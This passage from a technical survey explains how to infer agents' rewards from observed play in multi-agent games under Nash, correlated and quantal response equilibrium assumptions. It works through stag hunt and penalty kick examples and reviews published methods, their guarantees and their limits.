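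Wang and Klabjan tested their method on a chasing game on a 5×5 grid, with two predators against two prey and 390,625 states. The predators' reward depended on the larger of the two prey's distances to their nearest predators. Wang and Klabjan trained near-equilibrium players, then made each one take a wrong step with probability 5%, 10% or 20%. The rewards their method recovered had correlations of 0.65 to 0.68 with the true reward at all three error rates. The correlations were at most 0.28 for their adaptation of Lin, Beling and Cogill's method and at most 0.11 for their adaptation of Reddy and colleagues' method. Predators trained on the reward from Wang and Klabjan's method did 10% to 13% worse than equilibrium play, compared with 24% to 69% worse for the Lin adaptation and 100% to 200% worse for the Reddy adaptation.

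The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The older algorithms work with tables of states, and one of them would have needed about 19.5 million constraints here, so Wang and Klabjan had to rebuild both with neural networks and approximations. They also guided all three methods with a penalty term that favoured rewards falling with the average distance between predators and prey, though they checked that this term alone produced quite different behaviour. The mistakes were also random, and people who misjudge a game in a consistent way would be harder to tell apart from people with different rewards.

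A more recent method avoids computing equilibria. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, study games with continuous actions, such as how much to produce, and assume that payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters $\theta$. For each observation $\hat x$ they add up what every player could have gained by choosing its best response to the others' observed actions:

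$$\ell_{\text{sub}}(\theta;\hat x) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[\,U_i(x_i,\hat x_{-i};\theta) - U_i(\hat x;\theta)\,\big].$$

This loss is the destabilizer's objective from Goktas and colleagues, averaged over many observations that need not all be equilibria of the same rewards. It is convex in $\theta$. The algorithm reduces it by computing each player's best response and shifting $\theta$ so that the observed actions compare better with that response. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number only rescales the loss, so the observer has to fix the scale in advance, for example by making the parameters sum to 1.

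The usual alternative, inverse variational inequalities, checks only the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action. At an equilibrium inside the allowed range, this slope should be zero. Feik and colleagues prove that their loss is never larger than the slope-based loss. They also prove that, in games that pull play strongly enough towards a single equilibrium, the error in predicted behaviour goes to zero as their loss does.

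They compared the two methods on simulated Cournot competition, with 20 firms selling in some or all of seven markets. They generated 50 games, computed equilibria under 20 demand conditions in each, added noise to the quantities, and tested predictions under 50 new conditions. Without noise, both methods predicted almost perfectly. Once the noise passed about 5% of the size of the equilibrium quantities, the slope-based method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's grew gradually. With heavy noise, more data made the slope-based method worse. That method can fit contradictory observations by making the inferred payoffs so flat that every slope is close to zero, a subtler version of the zero reward. The new method computes the full gain from a best response, which keeps more information about how payoffs curve.

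This advantage depends on the curvature. Feik and colleagues show that the two losses are identical when each player's payoff is linear in its own action. Matrix games meet this condition because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own mixing probabilities. The stag hunt also has three equilibria, so the guarantee about predictions doesn't apply to it.

The loss can still accommodate an occasional hare if the observer scores each morning separately. Suppose the partner always hunts stag, and the hunter joins in on 90 mornings out of 100 and hunts hare on the other 10. The average loss is $0.1x$ if $x$ is positive and $0.9|x|$ if it is negative. With the size of $x$ fixed at 1, the loss is lowest at the true value, $x = 1$, and the ten hares count as mistakes. But the observer has to fix the size of $x$ itself. Fixing only the total $|x| + |y|$ would let the algorithm set $x$ to zero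 and put everything into $y$, which gives zero loss because the partner never hunted hare.

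## Assuming the agents play a correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose their actions independently given the state. Real agents often share information that the observer hasn't recorded. Drivers at a junction see the same traffic light, and hunters who have met many times remember the same past hunts. Their actions are then correlated in a way that no set of independent policies can reproduce. A correlated equilibrium allows this, as long as no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior.

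Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that players in a repeated matrix game can produce the shared signal themselves by following a simple learning rule. After each round, a player calculates how much more it would have earned so far if it had played a different action every time it played its latest one. It then switches to that action with a probability proportional to this regret. If everyone follows the rule, the long-run frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, with the history of play serving as the signal. Assuming a correlated equilibrium can therefore suit agents who are still adapting to each other, whereas assuming a Nash equilibrium requires that they have finished adapting.

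Assuming a correlated equilibrium also has a computational advantage, as Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) point out in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*. Nash equilibria are hard to find in general, but for known rewards the correlated equilibrium conditions are linear in the joint distribution, so a linear program can find a solution. In a two-player coordination game such as the stag hunt, the correlated equilibria form a polytope with five corners, three of which are the Nash equilibria. At each of the other two, both hunters go for stag a third of the time, both go for hare a third of the time, and one particular hunter goes for stag while the other goes for hare the rest of the time. This pattern requires private recommendations rather than a public signal such as the weather, because a hunter told to go for stag must not know what the partner was told.

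### From joint frequencies to rewards

Take a game with one state, and let $p(a)$ be the frequency of joint action $a$. An agent told to play $a_i$ can work out how likely each combination of the others' actions is, given that recommendation. Obeying has to be worth at least as much on average as any alternative $a_i'$. Multiplying through by the probability of the recommendation gives

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[R_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

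The observer knows $p$ and wants $R_i$, so these are again linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, with a separate set for each agent. In the stag hunt there are two per hunter, one for each recommendation. Writing the hunter's own action first, they are

$$p_{SS}\,x + p_{SH}\,y \ge 0, \qquad p_{HS}\,x + p_{HH}\,y \le 0.$$

Suppose the hunters go for stag on clear mornings and hare on cloudy ones, and half the mornings are clear. Then $p_{SS} = p_{HH} = 1/2$, and the inequalities reduce to $x \ge 0$ and $y \le 0$. The second inequality rules out a hunter who prefers stag whatever the partner does. If the hunters always went for stag, the observer would learn only that $x \ge 0$ and could not rule out that preference.

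The observer needs the joint frequencies for this. In every row below, each hunter goes for stag on half the mornings, so their separate policies look the same from row to row.

| Joint behaviour | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
| Same animal every morning | $x \ge 0$, $y \le 0$ |
| Separate fair coin tosses | $y = -x$ |
| Different animals every morning | $x \le 0$, $y \ge 0$ |

Multiplying the separate policies together can even exclude the true reward. If 70% of mornings are clear, each hunter goes for stag 70% of the time. An observer who assumed their choices were independent would conclude that $0.7x + 0.3y = 0$, which the true values $x = 1$ and $y = -1$ violate.

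In a Markov game, Q-values take the place of payoffs. With $r_i$, $B$, $P$ and $G$ defined as in the Nash case, but with $B$ averaging over the joint policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ even when it doesn't factor, agent $i$'s Q-function is

$$Q_i = \big[\,I + \gamma P (I - \gamma G)^{-1} B\,\big]\, r_i.$$

Substituting this into the correlated equilibrium condition gives one constraint for each state, recommendation and alternative action, and each is still linear in $r_i$. The joint frequencies now determine both what an agent can infer from its recommendation and the value of future play.

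In a game with 100 states and two agents with five actions each, a correlated equilibrium imposes 2,000 inequalities per agent, four times as many as a Nash equilibrium. If the observed policy factors into independent policies, the feasible reward set is the same as under Nash, because a recommendation carries no information about the other agents. If the policy doesn't factor, no reward makes it a Nash equilibrium, but some reward can still make it a correlated equilibrium.

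### Solving for the rewards

*An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings* (Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues, 2013) turned the one-state inequalities into a linear program. The user supplies a parametric form for each agent's utility, and the program computes the feasible set of parameters. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues object that this treats the observed frequencies as the equilibrium itself, when they are only a sample from it. They instead fit the equilibrium and the rewards together by maximum likelihood.

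How much this matters depends on the data. If the hunters follow the weather for 100 mornings and one of them slips once, the true reward still satisfies the inequalities, because one slip has little effect among the 50 or so mornings with each recommendation. But if both hunters otherwise always go for stag, a single choice of hare still forces $x = 0$, as under an exact Nash assumption, because that choice is the only evidence about what the hunter does when told "hare".

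One of the five variants that Lin and colleagues studied narrows the set by assuming that the agents play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total value. This adds information that $x$ and $y$ don't contain about which outcomes the agents jointly prefer, but it can mislead if the agents actually play a different equilibrium. For example, the weather rule earns the two hunters a total of 3 on average, while always hunting stag would earn them 4. An observer who assumed that they had picked the best equilibrium would have to conclude, wrongly, that hunting hare together is worth as much in total as hunting stag together.

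A linear program can also be too large to solve, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If ten drivers each choose among four routes, there are about a million joint actions. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) show that the inference still takes polynomial time in many games whose rewards depend on a few parameters. For example, if a driver's delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it, a network of 12 roads needs 120 parameters per driver, one for each combination of road and number of users.

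Each constraint then has one coefficient per parameter. For the parameter "three drivers on this road", the coefficient compares the driver's chance of experiencing that outcome when obeying with the chance when deviating. Summing over a million joint outcomes would be slow, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the equilibrium to be described compactly, as a mixture of a modest number of joint policies in which drivers choose independently. Under each of these policies, an algorithm can compute the distribution of the number of other drivers on a road by adding one driver at a time. Similar methods work when agents affect only their neighbours in a network, or schedule jobs on shared machines.

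A Nash equilibrium is a single joint policy in which the agents act independently, so the result covers it too. The result doesn't guarantee that the rewards are correct. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the parameters to sum to 1 to exclude the zero reward, but in network games a reward that is the same for every outcome is still allowed.

The problem becomes NP-hard when the observer doesn't know which agents affect each other. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that at least one of the three conditions in every clause is met. They build a game for each clause and give the observer three candidate networks for it, each linking a different variable's player to a dummy player. Choosing a network means choosing which condition in the clause to meet. The players' rewards must be the same in every game, so no rewards fit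 if the chosen conditions require a variable to be both true and false.

An observer with one game and three candidate networks could run the linear program three times. With 20 games there are about 3.5 billion combinations to try, and the proof makes it unlikely that any shortcut works in every case.

### Predicting behaviour with maximum entropy

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, had earlier approached the problem by trying to predict agents' behavior from a small number of observations, including their behavior in a changed game. They also wanted to estimate the rewards along the way. Their method doesn't require the observed play to be an exact equilibrium.

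It assumes that agent $i$'s payoff is a weighted sum of known features, $R_i(a) = w^\top \phi_i(a)$, with the same unknown weights $w$ for everyone. For drivers, the features might be travel time and fuel. A deviation $f$ is a rule such as "when told to take the highway, take the back road". The method first computes how much each deviation would change the features on average:

$$g_f(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,\big[\phi_i(f(a_i),a_{-i}) - \phi_i(a)\big].$$

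The agent's regret for not making the deviation is its expected gain from deviating, $w^\top g_f(p)$. In a correlated equilibrium, no deviation has positive regret.

The observer doesn't know $w$, so Waugh and colleagues require the predicted distribution $\hat p$ to be at least as stable as the observed one whatever the weights are:

$$\max_f\, w^\top g_f(\hat p) \;\le\; \max_f\, w^\top g_f(p) \qquad \text{for every } w.$$

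This requirement is awkward to solve directly because it contains the product of two unknowns, $w$ and $\hat p$. But a point extends no further than a set of other points in any direction exactly when it lies in their convex hull, so the requirement holds if and only if each predicted vector $g_f(\hat p)$ is a weighted average of the observed ones. That condition is linear, and Waugh and colleagues call the set of distributions that satisfy it the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

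Many distributions usually qualify. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds the fewest assumptions. Among all the qualifying distributions, it also has the smallest log-loss in the worst case. (Log-loss penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what then happens.)

In practice, Waugh and colleagues solve the dual problem, which has a vector $\lambda_f$ for each deviation in place of a probability for each joint action. The prediction takes the form

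$$\hat p(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_f \lambda_f^\top \big[\phi_i(f(a_i),a_{-i}) - \phi_i(a)\big]\Big),$$

so an outcome is unlikely if the agents would regret it. Each $\lambda_f$ acts as a candidate for the reward weights, and a weighted average of them serves as the estimate of $w$. A gradient method adjusts the vectors until the predicted regrets fit the observed ones.

In the stag hunt, if $x$ and $y$ are the two unknown weights and the hunters follow the weather, only the observed distribution qualifies, so entropy doesn't affect the choice. The method helps when a game has many more outcomes than features. The number of observations needed to estimate the regrets grows only with the logarithm of the number of deviations times the number of features, and doesn't depend directly on the number of joint actions.

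Waugh and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated drivers with four routes each, which gives 16,384 joint outcomes. The drivers cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel, and they played an approximate correlated equilibrium that maximised their total welfare. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Estimating the joint distribution by counting outcomes became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations.

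Waugh and colleagues then changed the game by adding a highway, adding a driver, making fuel matter more or putting construction on the main road. The method's log-loss in the four new games was between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic model. Uniform guessing scored about 6.8 and the true distribution about 2.7. The method's forecasts were good, though the true rewards were weighted sums of features it already had. They scored only the forecasts, so the tests don't show how close the inferred weights came to the true ones.

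### When an agent can ignore the mediator

An observer may want to replace the mediator as well as explain it, for example by training a new route-planning app on the recommendations of an old one. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, show that copying the old mediator's results isn't enough. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward when everyone obeys mediator $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ its reward when it alone follows a deviation $\phi$. With $\sigma_E$ for the original mediator, they compare two measures of the copy:

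$$\text{value gap} = \max_i\,\big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big], \qquad \text{regret gap} = \mathcal{R}(\sigma) - \mathcal{R}(\sigma_E),$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_\phi\,[J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma)]$ is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying. If the original mediator induces a correlated equilibrium, a copy with no regret gap does too.

A copy can have no value gap at all and still have a very large regret gap. Tang and colleagues construct a game of $H$ steps with two agents who share the same reward. Obedient agents never reach a certain state, but the first agent can get there by disobeying at the start. The original mediator's recommendations in that state leave the agent nothing to gain by disobeying again. The copy matches the original everywhere that obedient agents go, but recommends something else in that state, and a second act of disobedience then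 earns a reward at nearly every remaining step. The original's regret is 0 and the copy's is $H-2$. Unlimited demonstrations wouldn't help, because none of them contains the missing state. (The deviation here would benefit both agents, so the regret gap measures how unstable the recommendations are and not how much damage a deviation does.)

Inferring a reward first and then computing an equilibrium from it doesn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues give a game in which two agents earn 1 each if both choose the first action, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. If the agents always choose the first action, an observer could infer that each earns 1 whenever their actions match. Each agent choosing by its own fair coin toss is an equilibrium under the inferred reward, but not under the true one.

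Tang and colleagues fix this by assuming coverage, meaning that the demonstrations visit every state with probability at least $\beta$. They also assume that the original mediator can recover from any single wrong action with a loss of at most $u$. If the copy's average error on the demonstrated states is $\epsilon$, its regret gap is then at most on the order of $\epsilon u H/\beta$. This bound can be weak because $1/\beta$ can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Their algorithm MALICE removes the factor $1/\beta$ by giving more weight to errors in states that a deviating agent would visit often. Another algorithm, BLADES, does not need coverage because it queries the original mediator for its recommendations in those states.

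Both algorithms are theoretical, and Tang and colleagues report no experiments. Each pass of either algorithm goes through every deviation under consideration, and an agent with five actions and 100 states has $5^{500}$ possible deviations.

### Hidden signals

The assumption is weaker than Nash, and an observer who can't see the signal pays for this with a larger feasible set. Suppose a third of mornings are clear and both hunters go for stag, a third are cloudy and both go for hare, and a third are misty and each tosses a coin. An observer who records the weather learns from the misty mornings that $y = -x$. One who records only the actions gets $5x + y \ge 0$ and $x + 5y \le 0$. With $x$ fixed at 1, $y$ could then be anything from −5 to −0.2. (A record that pools several Nash equilibria for any other reason has the same effect.)

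We also can't tell from action frequencies why the agents' choices are linked. Two hunters can produce the same record by reacting to the weather, agreeing on a plan the night before, or obeying a chief. If the chief can punish disobedience, the inequalities needn't hold.

The signal may also affect the payoffs directly. Suppose one person can bring down a stag alone, but stags come out only on clear mornings. Each hunter then chooses by the weather and ignores the other, and the record again shows them always hunting the same animal. An observer without the weather data would infer $x \ge 0$ and $y \le 0$. If a hunter's reward doesn't depend on what the partner does, then $x = y$, and the only such reward in that set is $x = y = 0$, which makes the hunter indifferent between stag and hare. Adding the weather to the state allows the true explanation, but the original stag hunt still fits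 the data equally well. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see what one hunter does on a clear morning when it expects the other to hunt hare.

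## Assuming the agents play a quantal response equilibrium

Suppose each hunter goes for stag on 80% of mornings, and the two choose independently. In a Nash equilibrium, a hunter who uses both actions must be indifferent between them, so the observer would conclude that $0.8x + 0.2y = 0$. Assuming a correlated equilibrium leads to the same conclusion, because the choices are independent. But the true values are $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, which make the left side 0.6. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) allows the more natural explanation that the hunters prefer stag and go for hare by mistake on 20% of mornings.

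The observer can then infer how strong the preference is from the frequency of mistakes, because a hunter that cared more about the stag would hunt hare less often. The main advantage of assuming a QRE is that every action has positive probability, so the observer eventually sees all of them and can measure how much better one is than another, not only which is better. An occasional hare hunt also doesn't contradict the model. The assumption suits people who understand a game but play it imperfectly. It also suits many artificial agents, because designers often reward them for acting randomly during training, which produces policies of the logit form.

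### From frequencies to payoff differences

Take the logit formula for two of agent $i$'s actions and divide one probability by the other. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

$$\bar Q_i(a_i) - \bar Q_i(a_i') = \tau \log \frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i(a_i')}.$$

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of the two actions. Multiplied by the temperature, it equals the difference in their average payoffs. If a hunter goes for stag with probability $p$ and its partner does so with probability $q$, this becomes

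$$qx + (1-q)y = \tau \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When both probabilities are 80%, the log-odds are $\log 4 \approx 1.386$, so $0.8x + 0.2y = 1.386\,\tau$. The true game satisfies this equation at $\tau \approx 0.433$.

Even an observer who knows $\tau$ has one equation and two unknowns. The true values satisfy it, but so do $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, which describe a hunter that prefers stag whatever its partner does. Watching the same pair for longer would give a better estimate of the 0.6 on the left side, but it wouldn't determine $x$ and $y$.

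Observing the hunter with a second partner would determine both $x$ and $y$. Suppose the hunter also spends a season with someone who hunts stag half the time, and responds by hunting stag half the time itself. The hunter's log-odds of hunting stag are then zero, so $x + y = 0$. Combined with the first equation and a known temperature of 0.433, this gives $x = 1$ and $y = -1$. The second partner doesn't have to play an equilibrium strategy, as long as the hunter has learned what to expect from it. If partners had five actions, the observer would need to see the hunter with five partners whose policies were linearly independent.

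The partners also have to hunt stag at sufficiently different rates. If the second partner hunted stag 75% of the time instead of 50%, the two equations would be almost the same, and the same measurement errors would make the estimate of $x$ about four times less accurate and the estimate of $y$ about seven times less accurate.

Rare actions also make payoffs hard to estimate. With $n$ observations, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. After 100 mornings at 80%, it is 0.25, and the estimated payoff difference is 0.6, give or take about 0.1. At 98%, the observer would see only about two hares in 100 mornings, and the standard error would be 0.7. At 99.9%, there would probably be no hares, and the estimated payoff difference would be infinite. The method therefore works best when the agents make a moderate number of mistakes.

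### Several states

In a Markov game, the observer has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. The usual approach gives each agent a bonus in every state, equal to $\tau$ times the entropy of its own policy there. An agent that maximises reward plus bonus will choose a logit policy, and its value in a state is

$$V_i(s) = \tau \log \sum_{a_i} \exp\big(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)/\tau\big).$$

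This "soft" value is the logarithm of the denominator in the logit formula, times $\tau$. Taking the logarithm of the whole formula therefore gives $\tau \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \bar Q_i(s,a_i) - V_i(s)$. The Q-function is the average reward $\bar R_i$ plus the discounted value of the next state, with $\bar P_i$ for the transition probabilities averaged over the other agents' actions. Rearranging gives the formula that Freihaut and Ramponi use:

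$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \tau \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s').$$

The first term on the right comes from the observed behaviour. The other two are potential shaping, so the observer can replace $V_i$ with any function of the state without changing the policy that the reward explains.

The formula gives only the average reward, and the observer wants the reward for each joint action. Write $b$ for the partner's action and $\nu(b \mid s)$ for its probability. Freihaut and Ramponi show that a reward is feasible exactly when, for some choice of $V_i$,

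$$R_i(s,a_i,b) = \frac{1}{\nu(b \mid s)}\Big[\bar R_i(s,a_i) - \sum_{b' \ne b} \nu(b' \mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,b')\Big].$$

The observer can choose the rewards freely for all but one of the partner's actions, and the average then determines the last one. With two agents, five actions each and 100 states, each agent has 2,500 unknown rewards. The log-odds remove 400 degrees of freedom and leave 2,100. At a pure Nash equilibrium, once the freedom in $V_i$ is accounted for, the constraints are all inequalities, so they remove no degrees of freedom.

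In the stag hunt with 80% play and a known temperature, the feasible set is the line $x = 0.75 - 0.25y$. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 2, then $y$ is between $-2$ and $2$, so $x$ is between 0.25 and 1.25. The observer therefore knows that $x$ is positive, but not the sign of $y$.

Freihaut and Ramponi tested whether QRE data lead to better rewards in a small two-player coordination game. They inferred a reward from an observed equilibrium 10,000 times in all. Rewards inferred from a QRE correlated more closely with the true ones than rewards inferred from a Nash equilibrium, and they created no new pure equilibria. The theory doesn't guarantee the second result, because it depends on which feasible reward the algorithm picks. For example, $x = -0.25$ and $y = 4$ lie on the line above, but they describe hunters who prefer to chase different animals.

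### Errors and sample sizes

An observer works with estimates of both policies and of the transition probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the agent's own policy, and let hats mark estimates. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that for every feasible reward $R$ there is a reward $\hat R$ that is feasible for the estimated problem and satisfies

$$|R - \hat R| \le \frac{1}{\nu(b \mid s)\,\hat\nu(b \mid s)}\Big[\tau\,|\log\mu - \log\hat\mu| + \gamma \max_{b'}\Big|\sum_{s'} V(s')(P - \hat P)\Big| + R_{\max}\sum_{b'}|\nu - \hat\nu|\Big],$$

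where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. (The version in their appendix has an extra factor of 2.) The terms in the brackets are the errors from the agent's own log-odds, the transitions and the partner's policy. The fraction in front multiplies all of them. It is about 1.6 for an action that the partner takes 80% of the time, 25 for one at 20% and 10,000 for one at 1%. An agent's reward against a rare partner action is hard to estimate because that action contributes little to the average.

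They then bound the number of samples, assuming that the observer can query a simulator at any state and joint action. If every action has probability at least $\Delta_{\min}$, the number needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of actions. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the most that an agent could gain by deviating, entropy bonus included, from a policy computed with the inferred rewards. The guarantee covers the feasible set as a whole. It says that each true reward has a suitable counterpart in the estimated set, but not which member of that set the observer should choose.

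Their bound for pure Nash equilibria is the same except that it lacks the factor $\Delta_{\min}^4$. In the stag hunt, lowering the temperature from 0.433 to 0.25 reduces the probability of the rarer action from 20% to about 2%, which makes the bound nearly 8,000 times larger. A small temperature makes $\Delta_{\min}$ smaller, although Freihaut and Ramponi suggest in their appendix that it helps to keep $\Delta_{\min}$ large. The bound also grows with the number of joint actions, which is almost 10 million in every state for ten agents with five actions each.

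### Identifying average rewards

While its partner's policy stays the same, the agent responds to the average reward $\bar R_i$. Even this average can't be identified from one policy, because $V_i$ can be chosen freely. For single agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that seeing the agent pursue the same reward in a second environment can solve the problem, and Rolland and colleagues turned this into a rank condition in 2022. Freihaut and Ramponi extend the condition to games, where a change of partner can replace a change of environment.

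Suppose the agent has the same average reward with two partners, but they lead it through the states differently. Writing the inversion formula for each partner and subtracting one from the other eliminates the reward:

$$\big(I - \gamma_1 \bar P^{(1)}_{a}\big)V^{(1)} - \big(I - \gamma_2 \bar P^{(2)}_{a}\big)V^{(2)} = \tau\big(\log \mu^{(2)}_a - \log \mu^{(1)}_a\big) \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

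There are $2|S|$ unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The average reward is therefore identifiable up to that constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2|S|-1$.

The problem is the assumption that the two averages are equal. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns $2q$ on average and hunting hare earns 1. A partner with a different $q$ changes the average reward for hunting stag, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is most useful when the agent's reward doesn't depend on the partner's action, or when the environment changes but the partner doesn't.

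The observer also can't predict from the average reward how the agent would act with a new partner. With the 80% partner, the hunter gains 0.6 on average by choosing stag. With a partner who hunts stag half the time, it would hunt stag 50% of the time if $y = -1$ and 85% of the time if $y = 1$.

### Separable rewards

Freihaut and Ramponi find an exception when the reward is separable, that is, the sum of a part $R_A(s,a)$ that depends on the agent's own action and a part $R_B(s,b)$ that depends on its partner's. If the partner keeps the same policy in two environments with different transitions, $R_B$ cancels when the observer subtracts the two equations. The observer can then recover $R_A$ up to an offset in each state, again provided that the matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. The offset comes from the partner's average contribution.

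They also give a condition for partners with different policies. It sets $R_B$ to zero for one reference action and requires a rank of $|S|(|B|+1)-1$. (This rank is from the appendix; the main text gives a larger one, which exceeds the number of columns in the matrix.) But no game can meet this condition. Suppose the first partner hunts stag 80% of the time in every state and the second 50%, and the hunter gets a bonus of 1 whenever its partner hunts stag. The bonus adds 0.8 to the hunter's average reward in every state with the first partner and 0.5 with the second. Since the addition is constant with each partner, the hunter behaves as before, and the observer can't detect the bonus. When the partners' policies vary from state to state, a bonus that varies with them can't be detected either.

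Separability is also a strong assumption, because it rules out the kind of reward that makes the stag hunt a coordination problem. In the stag hunt it would mean that $x = y$, so that the hunter's preference between stag and hare doesn't depend on its partner. Agents in a separable game can still affect each other by changing the state, for example by blocking a path.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, both players' log-odds are evidence about the same payoffs. Consider a striker taking penalties against a goalkeeper. Let the striker's chance of scoring be $\alpha$ with a shot to an uncovered left side and $\beta$ with a shot to an uncovered right side, and zero if the goalkeeper covers the correct side. Suppose the striker shoots left 40% of the time and the goalkeeper covers the left 70% of the time. Their log-odds give

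$$0.3\alpha - 0.7\beta = -0.405\,\tau, \qquad 0.4\alpha - 0.6\beta = 0.847\,\tau,$$

and the solution is $\alpha = 8.4\,\tau$ and $\beta = 4.2\,\tau$. The striker is about twice as good on the left, even though it usually shoots right. Someone who only counted the shots would have got this backwards.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, turn this into a general method. They assume that the payoffs are weighted sums of $d$ known features, with a vector of weights $\theta$. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, comparing each action with a reference action gives $m + n - 2$ linear equations:

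$$X\theta = \tau\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ holds the log-odds and $X$ the corresponding average differences in features. The observer can identify the weights exactly when $X$ has rank $d$. This requires $d \le m+n-2$, so a game with five actions on each side and 25 payoffs can have at most eight weights. The condition can also fail in a small model. If the striker were equally good on both sides, both players would choose each side half the time, and both equations would reduce to $\alpha = \beta$. The observer couldn't tell how good the striker was.

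The algorithm counts how often each player takes each action, puts the frequencies into $X$ and $\ell$, and solves for $\theta$ by least squares. With $N$ observations, the sum of squared errors over the whole payoff matrix is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most on the order of

$$\frac{m^2 + n^2 + (m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The typical error therefore halves when the number of observations quadruples. The constants in this bound depend on how rare the rarest action is.

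If the rank of $X$ is too low, Liao and colleagues return every $\theta$ that comes close enough to solving the equations and isn't too large. This set approaches the true feasible set at the same rate. Barbara and colleagues found that, with exact Nash equilibria, no finite record is long enough in general. That problem doesn't arise here, because a QRE has no inequalities that an unseen action could turn into equalities. A small error in a probability causes only a small error in an equation, provided the probability isn't close to zero.

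For Markov games with a fixed number of rounds, Liao and colleagues work backwards from the last round. They infer that round's Q-function and use it to calculate the value of each state. They then subtract the discounted value of the next state from the Q-function one round earlier to get the earlier round's reward. A round's reward is identifiable only if the rank condition holds in that round and all later ones. The error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of recorded games, if the probability of reaching each state in each round is above some fixed minimum. When some states are too rare for this, the observer can fit a logistic model of the players' policies that shares data between states, but this controls the error only on average.

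### Temperature and scale

The solution for the penalty game was in multiples of $\tau$ because the logit formula depends only on the ratio of payoff to temperature, so doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. A careful hunter who cares little about the stag can therefore behave exactly like a careless one who cares a great deal. Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature, which is rarely true in practice.

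Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the temperature along with the payoffs, again in zero-sum games. They require the weights to have a known length, $\|\theta\| = C$. Their algorithm first solves $X\hat w = \ell$ by least squares, which estimates the ratio $\theta/\tau$. It then sets

$$\hat\tau = \frac{C}{\|\hat w\|}, \qquad \hat\theta = \hat\tau\,\hat w.$$

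This identifies both the weights and the temperature exactly when $X$ has rank $d$ and at least one log-odds value differs from zero. If both players choose uniformly at random, the observer can't tell whether the stakes are zero or the noise is infinite.

They tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, five features, a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1. With 10,000 observations, the average errors in the weights over 50 trials were:

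| Method | Temperature | Error in $\theta$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virk and colleagues | Estimated | 0.12 |
| Liao and colleagues | Correct value, 2 | 0.14 |
| Liao and colleagues | Wrong value, 1 | 0.50 |
| Liao and colleagues | Wrong value, 4 | 1.04 |

The errors in the last two rows are about what we should expect, since halving or doubling a vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 or 1. The method in the first row used the true length of $\theta$, which the others didn't have, so its lower error doesn't show that estimating the temperature is better than knowing it. Virk and colleagues replace outside knowledge of the temperature with outside knowledge of the length of $\theta$.

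If the observer gets $C$ wrong, the estimated weights and temperature are wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right. Virk and colleagues confirmed this for values of $C$ from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. In a Markov game with eight states and five actions per player, the errors in the weights, temperature and rewards again fell at a rate close to one over the square root of the number of observations, and estimating the transition probabilities from the same data made little difference to the estimated rewards.

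In the stag hunt, the equations for the two partners give $x/\tau = 2.31$ and $y/\tau = -2.31$, whatever the temperature. These ratios show that the hunter wants to do the same as its partner. To find the sizes of $x$ and $y$, the observer needs to know one payoff difference from another source. If the price of hares shows that the hunter loses 1 by going home with nothing, then $y = -1$, and the equations give $x = 1$ and $\tau = 0.433$. Without a known payoff difference for each hunter, the observer can't tell which of the two cares more.

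### When the equilibrium is unique

Freihaut and Ramponi turned to QREs because a single Nash equilibrium left the rewards too ambiguous, and they state that adding entropy to a Markov game gives it a unique equilibrium. This is true of zero-sum games, where the entropy bonus makes the payoff strictly concave in one player's strategy and strictly convex in the other's, so it has only one saddle point. It is also true of any one-round game with enough noise, because the agents then respond so weakly to each other that only one combination of policies is consistent.

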